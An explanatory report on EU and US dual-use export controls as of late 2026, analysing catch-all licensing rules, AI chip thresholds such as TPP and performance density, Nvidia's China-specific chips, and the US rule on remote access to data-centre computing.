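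Exporters benefit mainly from having the same entry apply in all 27 member states. Finland told the Commission that the 2025 update had superseded everything on its national list except a few entries on chips, computers and related technology, but the July 2026 compilation still has Spanish entries for quantum computers and Dutch entries for lithography. A national list can remain useful where its criteria are wider than those in Annex I, or where a government wants to act before the other 26 agree.

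The 500 series also has its own consensus problem. Every member state supported the 2025 commitments, and the Commission's legal argument would be weaker without that support. Russia can no longer block such an entry, but an EU government might do so to protect an important manufacturer. This is a much smaller obstacle than Russia was, because EU governments have a common market to preserve and broadly similar security interests.

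### The 2026 update

Member states accepted another set of commitments in time for the next revision, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which has been in force since 20 November 2026. When the Commission announced the changes, The Brussels Times reported that the regulation combines these commitments with decisions that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group took in 2025.

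The update enlarged the 500 series considerably. The additions AEB lists for entry 3B501 include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning single wafers. Entry 3A501, on electronic components, gained more integrated circuits, semiconductor power switches and a type of sensor that measures the angle of a rotating shaft. Elsewhere, the update added certain software libraries for information security and technology for developing the compressors in gas turbines.

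Equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials was on Spain's national list before it was added to Annex I, and quantum computers were also on national lists first. In such cases a national list works as a trial run, because exporters and licensing officers have used a definition before the other states have to accept one. But companies in the first country face a restriction that their competitors elsewhere in the EU do not.

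The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation. Its public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026 and included a separate survey for universities and researchers (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*).

### Controls that depend on use

Even the longest list leaves out ordinary products that a weapons programme might need, such as pumps, valves and laboratory software. Articles 4 and 5 of the regulation cover such cases with catch-all controls. Article 10 combines a list with a catch-all, since it applies only when an item is on another member state's list and its intended use raises concern.

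| Article | Unlisted items it can reach | What triggers a licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any dual-use item | Possible use in weapons of mass destruction or missiles for them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or use as parts for illegally exported military goods |
| 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Possible use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
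| 9 | Items that a state chooses | A national measure on public security or human rights grounds |
| 10 | Items on another state's published list | Notice from the exporter's own authorities of a use that threatens public security or human rights |

Under Article 4, an exporter's duties depend on how much it knows. If the authorities inform a company that its pumps may be intended for a chemical weapons plant, it needs a licence to export them. If the company already knows of that use and the authorities have not contacted it, it must notify them, and they decide whether to require a licence. The common EU rule imposes no duty on a company that only suspects such a use.

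Article 4(3) also allows member states to require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses. According to the 2026 information note, 15 states apply this stricter rule: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium applies it in Flanders and Wallonia but not in Brussels. The other 11 do not apply it, including Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, which are four of the EU's five largest economies.

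A country marked "no" in that table can still have strict controls. German officials can restrict an individual transaction that endangers the country's essential security interests, and a separate rule covers unlisted items for nuclear installations in nine countries, including Iran and Pakistan. The difference is that a Swedish exporter with good reason to suspect a missile programme must apply for a licence, whereas a German exporter with the same suspicion can generally wait for the authorities to get in touch.

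Article 5 covers items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data, such as software that extracts messages from a phone. Companies must first judge for themselves whether a product fits this definition. If an unlisted product is in doubt, national and Commission experts consider it case by case. Only nine states, plus parts of Belgium, have added a suspicion rule for these items. In 2024 authorities received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, listed and unlisted, and refused 13. Most applications were for equipment that intercepts telecommunications, which suggests that the controls mainly reach companies that already know their business is regulated.

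It is hard to tell how often authorities use the catch-all in Article 4. The Commission's annual report puts "other/non-listed items" at €3.2 billion, or 9% of the value of individual licences in 2024. But the report's definition of individual licences includes those that states require under national control measures, so Dutch chipmaking machines may account for much of the figure.

### Research without a known end use

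Suppose a university group has written a program that lets small warehouse robots coordinate their movements without a central controller. No EU or national list covers it. A laboratory in another country asks for the unpublished code, and neither side knows whether anyone will use it for delivery robots or military drones.

The common EU rule is unlikely to stop the transfer. The group knows of no military use to report, and the authorities have probably never heard of the project. The words "are or may be intended" let officials act on incomplete evidence, for example if an intelligence service suspects that the laboratory works for a missile programme. But the evidence still has to point to some use or user. It cannot be enough that a program could help a drone swarm, because every dual-use item has a possible military use by definition. If that were enough to trigger Article 4, the catch-all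 would cover every dual-use item and Annex I would be superfluous.

A stricter national rule changes the outcome only if there are grounds for suspicion. If the researchers learn that the laboratory shares staff with a missile design institute, a group in Ireland would need a licence for the code, but a group in the Netherlands would have no duty under Article 4 until its suspicion became knowledge or the authorities contacted it. In both countries, information about the partner matters more than the strategic importance of the research field.

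The military part of Article 4, which covers conventional weapons, also requires the destination to be under an arms embargo. The EU's restrictions on arms sales to China rest on a political declaration from 1989, and it is doubtful whether that counts as an embargo under the regulation. One Dutch general licence excludes all countries under an arms embargo as defined there, but also excludes China by name, alongside countries such as India and Vietnam. This suggests that Dutch officials do not think the definition covers China. If they are right, a Dutch researcher could know that the code was meant for an ordinary Chinese military drone and still have no duty to report it under this part of Article 4.

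Under a broader rule, Finland can require a licence for an unlisted item if its possible use would significantly endanger public security or Finland's national security. The rule does not require an embargo or a link to weapons of mass destruction, but officials still need to identify a dangerous use.

Researchers also advise and train their partners, which falls under the separate rules on technical assistance. Only five states (Croatia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Sweden) and the Flemish Region extend their suspicion rules to assistance with unlisted items. In the other states, a researcher with the same suspicion could explain the program to the partner in a seminar without having to notify anyone under these rules.

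All of these controls can stop a transfer only before it is complete. Customs officials can hold a crate while colleagues investigate the buyer, but an email arrives within seconds. If the foreign laboratory gives the code to a drone manufacturer two years later, the authorities can require a licence for the next version, but they cannot recall the version already sent.

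## AI chips in the EU control list

AI chips are easier to control through a list than emailed code because they are shipped as physical goods, few companies design the fastest ones, and each chip's data sheet gives its speed. Until November 2025, Annex I used a measure of computer speed that had little to do with AI.

### The older measure of computer speed

Entry 4A003 covers digital computers whose Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) exceeds 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). A teraFLOPS is a trillion floating point operations per second. In floating point arithmetic, a computer stores each number as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The more bits it uses per number, the more precise the result.

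APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with 64 bits or more. The European Commission's November 2025 text of Annex I gives the method:

1. For each processor, find FPO, the largest number of such operations it can perform in one clock cycle.
2. Divide FPO by the length of the cycle, t, to get the processor's rate: R = FPO ÷ t.
3. Multiply each rate by a weight, W, and add up the results:

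APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. A vector processor has built-in instructions that calculate with long rows of 64-bit numbers at once, and the definition also sets a minimum size for the internal stores that hold those rows.

A server processor might have 64 cores, each performing 32 such operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles per second. Its rate would be 64 × 32 × 3 billion, or about 6.1 teraFLOPS. It is not a vector processor, so its APP would be about 1.8 WT.

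Counting only 64-bit operations made sense when the main worry was simulation. A simulation of the airflow around a missile repeats its calculations millions of times, and small rounding errors add up. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so AI chips do most of their calculations with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits. None of these calculations count towards APP, so a chip that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it trains a model.

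### Two AI servers under the old entry

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells its H100 (2022) and B300 (2025) in servers with eight chips each. The B300 server is more than twice as fast as the H100 server at 16-bit calculations, but Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. The figures below are rounded from Nvidia's specifications and leave out the servers' ordinary processors, which would add only a little.

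| | Eight H100s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 7,900 teraFLOPS | 18,000 teraFLOPS |
| 64-bit speed | 536 teraFLOPS | 10 teraFLOPS |
| APP with a weight of 0.3 | 161 WT | 3 WT |
| APP with a weight of 0.9 | 482 WT | 9 WT |
| Above 70 WT? | Yes | No |

Entry 4A003 covers the older server but does not cover the newer one, which is much better at AI. It is debatable whether their chips count as vector processors, but the result is the same whichever weight is applied.

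The result for the H100 server depends on adding its chips together, because a single H100 has an APP of about 20 WT, or 60 with the higher weight. Exporters must add up the APP of processors that work simultaneously and share memory, meaning each can reach the others' memory through hardware alone. Nvidia's NVLink connections appear to meet that test inside a server. Exporters may not add up processors joined by a local area network, so a hall of a hundred networked B300 servers counts as a hundred computers of 3 WT each.

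Shipping the H100s separately might not have avoided the control, because entry 4A003 also covers electronic assemblies specially designed to be combined into a machine above 70 WT, even if each assembly is below that limit. But it exempts assemblies designed for a product family whose largest configuration stays within the limit, which again favours chips with little 64-bit speed.

### "Neural network integrated circuits"

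Another old entry in Annex I, 3A001.a.9, consists of the words "Neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold or definition, so it might seem to cover every AI chip. A related entry covers "neural computers", which it defines as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of connections between their components based on earlier data.

An H100, by contrast, is a general-purpose digital processor that multiplies large tables of numbers, and a neural network's connections exist only in the software and data it runs. The chip entry has no definition of its own, so an exporter could argue either way about whether it covers a chip marketed for neural networks. Since November 2025, however, a cross-reference beneath the entry has directed readers to a new entry, 3A501.a.16, for fast digital chips. The new entry would add little if the old wording already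 covered every chip that runs neural networks.

### The 2025 entry for AI chips

Entry 3A501.a.16 took effect on 15 November 2025 as part of the 500 series. It covers general-purpose integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. Unlike the older entry, which covers only computers above 70 WT, it includes items exactly at the threshold.

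The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the step that a neural network repeats most often. Manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied.

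Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip can typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both give about the same TPP. If the values differ, the exporter uses the highest. The exporter must also use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, even if the chip rarely reaches it.

Brochures often give two speeds, one for dense matrices and one for sparse matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a sparse one contains many zeros. Some chips can skip part of the work when the zeros follow a set pattern, which doubles the advertised speed. Annex I counts only the dense figure. For Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, the choice decides the outcome. Nvidia advertises 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparse matrices and 312 trillion with dense ones. The sparse figure would give a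 TPP of 9,984, but the correct value is

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

### An error in the list's own example

A technical note gives exporters two examples of how a chip can reach the threshold of 6,000. The first is 750 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits (750 × 8 = 6,000). The second is 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, so a chip would actually need 375 teraFLOPS.

The main US threshold for AI chips is 4,800. The US rule uses the same 16-bit example, which is arithmetically correct for that threshold. The EU's drafters probably adapted the US note and corrected only the 8-bit example.

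The mistake matters for chips such as the A100, which is faster than the chip in the example but below the threshold in the entry. The better reading is that the entry does not cover the A100, because an example cannot lower a threshold that the entry states expressly, especially when breaking the rule may be a crime. A cautious exporter would still ask the national authority before relying on that reading.

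### Which chips reach the threshold

The table applies the November 2025 formula to six Nvidia chips, using the dense speed that gives each chip its highest TPP. "Speed" is in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Speed | Bits | TPP | EU line: 6,000 | US line: 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | Below | Above |
| L40S | 733 | 8 | 5,864 | Below | Above |
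| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | Above | Above |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | Above | Above |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | Above | Above |

The EU threshold is a quarter higher than the US threshold of 4,800, though US rules have further criteria, so a chip below 4,800 may still need a US licence. The A100 and L40S, both data centre chips, fall between the two thresholds. A speed increase of less than 3% would put the L40S over the EU threshold too.

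The exact threshold hardly matters for the chips at the top of the table. A B300 has nine times the TPP that the entry requires, and the H100 would still be controlled if the EU doubled the threshold. The choice between 4,800 and 6,000 mainly affects older and cheaper chips, which many companies and universities still use.

The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gamers, but it needs a licence on the same terms as a data centre chip because entry 3A501.a.16 does not exempt consumer products. A computer that contains the card also needs a licence, because entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing at least one chip that 3A501.a.16 covers. The EU definition of an export includes items in a traveller's baggage, so a student who moves from Paris to São Paulo with such a computer is, in principle, exporting a listed item. The authorities are unlikely to penalise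 the student, but a shop that ships the same computer abroad has to take the rule seriously.

Under a note at the start of category 3, chips specially designed for other equipment take the control status of that equipment. This might exempt a processor made solely for one manufacturer's driver-assistance system. It does not exempt chips designed for ordinary computers and servers, because 4A507 covers those machines if they contain a listed chip.

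### The November 2026 update

The Brussels Times reports that the chips added to Annex I in November 2026 include some with one or more digital processing units. AEB places the new integrated circuits under 3A501. The newspaper's description closely resembles 3A501.a.16, so the update probably either widened that entry or added another beside it.

Neither account mentions a new TPP threshold or a correction to the faulty example. But the revision changed some technical definitions and control parameters, and a new entry could cover chips using a different measure. A company that classified the A100 or L40S as unlisted in 2025 therefore cannot rely on that result without checking the new text.

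### Finland's earlier entry

Finland began controlling AI chips in September 2024, more than a year before the EU did. *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024), the national control list attached to the Finnish export control act, already used a TPP threshold of 6,000. Its entry 3A901.c lists the kinds of product covered, including graphics processors, neural processors and chips designed for a single application. Entry 4A902 covers computers containing such chips.

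The number is the same as in the EU entry, but the Finnish one differs in other respects.

| | Finland, 3A901.c | EU, 3A501.a.16 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,000 or more | 6,000 or more |
| Data transfer | At least 600 gigabytes per second | No requirement |
| Bit length | Longest input or output | Longer input to the multiplication |
| Analogue computing units | Covered | Not covered |

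The data transfer requirement concerns how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding its working memory. Developers train large AI models by dividing the calculation among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. Requiring fast connections limits the Finnish entry to chips that suit this work. The RTX 5090 has a high enough TPP but connects through an ordinary computer slot at well under 600 gigabytes per second. The Finnish entry did not cover it when it went on sale in January 2025, but the EU entry has covered it since November 2025. The EU rule omits the transfer requirement, which makes it simpler and harder to evade by slowing a chip's connections, but it also controls a gaming product.

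The Finnish entry is wider for analogue chips, which calculate with continuous electrical or optical signals instead of digits. These chips have no obvious bit length, so the list multiplies their speed by 8. It counts 2N − 1 operations each time a unit combines N inputs. With 100 inputs, that means 100 multiplications and the 99 additions needed to sum the products.

The two definitions of bit length can also give different results for the same digital chip. An A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, which reduces rounding errors. The EU definition counts only the 16 bits. The Finnish definition refers to the longest input or output, which might be 32 bits if read literally. The A100's TPP would then be 9,984, and with connections of 600 gigabytes per second the chip would fall under the Finnish entry. The example in the Finnish list doesn't show whether this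 reading is correct, because it multiplies two processors by 200 trillion operations and 16 bits to reach 6,400 without mentioning the length of the output.

Because of such differences, Finland kept its national entry when the EU one took effect. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2025) explains that exporters must use the EU number for any chip the EU entry covers. The Finnish number remains for chips that only the national entry covers. An H100 exported from Helsinki therefore goes under 3A501.a.16, and a fast analogue chip may go under 3A901.c.

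This arrangement may not last, because the Finnish government sent parliament a bill on 5 November 2026 to remove overlaps between the Finnish act and the EU regulation (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Export Control News*, 2026). The chip entries overlap only in part, so deleting the Finnish one would end controls on some products unless the latest EU text covers them.

### Memory speed and chips below the line

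TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but running an AI model also depends on memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, which often takes longer than the calculations. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US limits on calculating speed. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it has more memory, which is also faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 for training models but a fairly good one for running them, and entry 3A501.a.16 does not distinguish between these uses.

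The entry also does not limit how many chips a buyer may have. Exporters add up the processing units on one chip, but not the chips in a computer. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of almost 40,000, about two and a half times that of one H100. The November 2025 text of 4A507 covers a computer with a single H100 but not this server, because none of the server's chips reaches a TPP of 6,000.

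The older computer entry does little to fill this gap. Eight linked A100s have a 64-bit speed of about 156 teraFLOPS, which gives an APP of 47 WT at the lower weight, well below the 70 WT limit. At the higher weight the APP would be 140 WT, so whether the entry covers them depends on how it defines a vector processor. An L40S has almost no 64-bit speed, so a server full of them stays far below the limit at either weight.

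Entry 4A003 also covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second per link. But it exempts internal connections, passive connections and network access controllers, which connect a computer to a shared network. Much of the ordinary networking equipment in a data centre is therefore probably not covered.

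A cluster built from weaker chips needs more servers, electricity and networking to match one built from stronger chips, and it loses more time as the chips exchange results. These disadvantages could be decisive for a company racing to train a leading model, but may matter little to a military laboratory training a modest image recognition program.

### Rented computing

A customer can rent computing time without owning or importing a chip. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents a thousand H100s in a data centre near Dublin. It sends its data and programs to Ireland and gets the results back. The chips stay in Ireland, so 3A501.a.16 and 4A507 do not require a licence. A licence would be needed only if another part of the transaction required one, for instance if the data centre sent the customer listed software. The rules on technical assistance might also apply if the provider's engineers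 helped the customer and the authorities had warned them of a weapons use.

Exporting controlled AI chips to a data centre outside the EU requires a licence, unless a general authorisation applies. When reviewing an application, the licensing officer can ask who will use the chips. Once the chips are installed, their owner can take on new customers without exporting anything from the EU, although the licence may set conditions.

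The United States has addressed this problem directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule published in November, restricts exports of advanced chips to certain foreign data centres. It covers those that supply large amounts of computing remotely to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Because the rule still works by restricting the supply of chips to data centres, it depends on exporters and data centres finding out who the customers are and who owns them. Neither 3A501.a.16 nor 4A507 has a comparable test, and in the Dublin example no chips are exported, so the EU would have no export to apply one to.

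### Training methods and papers on chip design

Better training methods can substitute for faster chips. If researchers halve the calculations needed to train a model, an A100 can do work that previously required a chip with a TPP of 9,984. The A100's TPP remains 4,992, and its legal status does not change.

The entries for computer software and technology do not cover the training method either. Entry 4D001 controls software specially designed for developing or producing the computers in 4A507, such as a program written to design an H100 server. A program that trains a language model on that server is not designed for either purpose. Entry 4E001 controls technology for the development, production or use of those computers, but only if it is "required" for the controlled performance. The training method does not meet that test, because the chips have a TPP of 6,000 whatever they are used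 for.

Chip design is different because the knowledge does lead to the listed product. Unpublished drawings that enable a chip to reach a TPP of 15,000 are technology required for its development, so sending them from the EU to a partner in Brazil needs a licence. Annex I also controls some chipmaking knowledge regardless of TPP. Entry 3E505 covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel carrying it. The entry expressly includes "process recipes", the settings for a particular manufacturing step.

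Published knowledge is exempt from all these controls. If engineers describe a faster multiplication circuit in a journal anyone can read, a chip designer in any country may use the article without an EU licence, even to develop a processor far above the threshold. The article alone may not be enough to build one, because a working chip also requires design software, unpublished manufacturing settings and access to an advanced factory.

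## AI chips in United States export rules

The EU modeled its AI chip entry on 3A090, an entry added in October 2022 to the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items. Nvidia has since designed several chips for China that fall just outside its criteria. The US Bureau of Industry and Security first responded by changing the criteria, but its later rules depend increasingly on who will use a chip.

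### The October 2022 criteria

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its TPP, a name the list adopted later, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out its working memory.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused applications.

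Like the condition in Finland's entry, the transfer condition kept most gaming cards off the list, but a manufacturer could avoid the control by slowing only a chip's connections. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023. It had the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence because its connections were also limited to 400 gigabytes per second.

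Slow connections matter less if programmers can keep the chips calculating while data are on the way. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the transfer limit evidently inconvenienced a skilled team but did not stop it.

### Performance density

BIS removed the transfer condition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), a rule that took effect that November. On its own, the TPP limit would have left another gap. A manufacturer could have replaced one chip with a TPP of 4,800 with three small ones at just under 1,600 each, plus a fourth to make up the difference, and let the customer connect them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

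performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (in square millimetres).

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable die area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that chipmakers use in their more advanced processes. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding silicon made with an older process.

The revised entry has two levels:

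| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

An exporter could sell data centre chips in paragraph b to China without a licence if it first notified BIS and BIS did not object. Both paragraphs exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers did not design or market for data centres. That exclusion already made intended use a criterion in an entry that otherwise relies on measurements.

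The next table applies both versions to Nvidia chips, using published specifications and die sizes. Transfer rates are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate | Density | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
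| L20 | 1,912 | 64 | 3.1 | Not covered | Not covered |
| L2 | 1,544 | 64 | 5.2 | Not covered | Not covered |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 64 | 7.7 | Not covered | Not covered (gaming card) |

Nvidia made the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D for China after the revision, and each falls just below a control threshold. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, the L20's performance density is slightly below 3.2, and the L2's TPP is 56 points below 1,600. The RTX 4090D's performance density is high enough for paragraph a, but the card falls outside it because it is a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800.

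The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with many of the processing units switched off. The idle silicon still counts towards the die area, so switching units off lowers the chip's performance density as well as its TPP. Because BIS no longer limited the transfer rate, Nvidia could give the H20 connections more than twice as fast as the H800's.

### A licence requirement for one chip

The H20's strength was its fast memory, which 3A090 did not measure. BIS had begun to control memory in December 2024, when *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (Federal Register, 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor) to the entry as paragraph c. But paragraph c covers memory only as a separate product, not when it is already packaged with a processor such as the H20.

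In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, transfer rate or a combination of the two. BIS can use such letters to impose a requirement on a single company without amending the list, much as EU authorities can under Article 4. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter stopped shipments, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

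A letter is quick to issue, and a manufacturer cannot design around it before it arrives. It also makes it harder for exporters to know what the law requires. An exporter could read all of 3A090, find the H20 below every threshold and wrongly conclude that it could ship the chip without a license.

In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the chip after all, and in August President Trump announced that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

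### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. That performance is far above the limit in control list entry 3A090.a. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy and left the limit unchanged, so exporters still need a licence but have a better chance of getting one.

The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials review applications to export these chips from the United States to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the applicant meets certain conditions. These include screening customers and limiting the volume of a chip sold in China to 50% of the volume sold in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

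The limits look as though BIS drew them around existing products:

| Chip | TPP (limit: 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit: 6,500) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is within the threshold by less than half a percent. Officials set that threshold to accommodate the chip, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with existing limits.

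This policy is hard to reconcile with the H20 letter on technical grounds. Nine months after stopping sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368, the government was prepared to consider sales of one almost seven times as fast, with more memory bandwidth. Supporters of the change could argue that American chips had improved and the H200 was no longer close to the best. That argument makes the acceptable performance level depend on the gap between the chips available to American and Chinese buyers, whereas 3A090 sets an absolute level.

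Licensing decisions also depend on where the buyer is and who owns it. Sales to a company in Shanghai may get case-by-case review, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China and for shipments to China from third countries. An exporter may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence to sell an H200 to a company in Shanghai than to that company's subsidiary in Singapore.

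The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. It also absorbed some older requirements, so when the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters came to doubt whether they needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes this uncertainty. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) that exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country require a licence wherever those companies are located, as they have since November 2023.

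### Renting chips abroad

That guidance dealt with companies that obtain chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 ends that freedom for large rentals. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the change "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026).

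The rule controls the export, re-export or transfer of a chip, although news reports often describe it as treating remote access as an export. These acts need a licence if the person carrying them out has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The common EU rule requires a higher degree of knowledge.

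Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. If the TPP of each chip simply counts towards the total, a customer crosses the line with:

- 2,404 A100s,
- 758 H100s or H200s, or
- 223 B300s.

Together, the thousand H100s that a Shanghai company rented near Dublin in the earlier example have a total processing performance of 15.8 million. Under the US rule, a supplier who knew of the plan would need a licence to ship the chips to Dublin. The supplier would need one even if the chips were made in Taiwan, because US rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

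The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres", which share work and data as a single system, so splitting the thousand chips between Dublin and Frankfurt would not avoid it if the sites were linked. The rule also covers later changes in use. If the Dublin data centre first serves Irish hospitals and then takes on the Shanghai company, its operator needs a licence, even though the chips stay where they are. The operator of a data centre that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies.

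The threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. A customer renting 757 H100s, one below the limit, could use as many chip-hours in about five months. Leading developers now use far more computing than that, so the limit would constrain them, but it still allows substantial training runs.

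The limit also favours older chips, which the drafters may not have intended. A B300 owes its high TPP to 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one. The limit allows 222 B300s or 757 H100s, but at 16 bits the B300s together are only about two thirds as fast as the H100s.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, depends entirely on what the chips are used for. The same chips in the same building need a licence if the Chinese customer trains a language model on them, but may not need one if it uses them to run an online shop. In comments on the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule controlled mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The 2026 rule partly addresses this objection by taking account of both, but it requires suppliers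 to find out what their customers' customers are doing.

### Five countries and a presumption about factories

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A server with these chips therefore needs a licence if it is going to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia, but not if it is going to an American-owned one and the supplier files the reports.

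The third part concerns manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs. A manufacturer has the layout of a chip but may not know its final total processing performance (TPP) or its buyer. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese designer after a die TSMC had made was found in a Huawei AI processor.

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. In an April notice, BIS (2026) set out three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved designers, approved packaging companies or designers that meet the rule's criteria for authorisation. Some of these limit the number of transistors. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the limit for a packaged chip without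 high-bandwidth memory is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. A packaging company can estimate the number of transistors from the silicon, but would need the designer's help to establish the TPP.

The November rule leaves fewer of these routes open to designers that are based, or have a parent company, in countries that now face a licence requirement. Two designers can therefore ask a factory to make chips with identical specifications and be treated differently because of where they or their parent companies are based.

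### The position in December 2026

The summary of the November rule mentions no change to the January policy on the H200. Read together, the two rules lead to these results:

| Transaction | Result |
|---|---|
| H200s from the US to a company in Shanghai | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| B300s from the US to the same company | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
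| H200s from the US to that company's Singapore subsidiary | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
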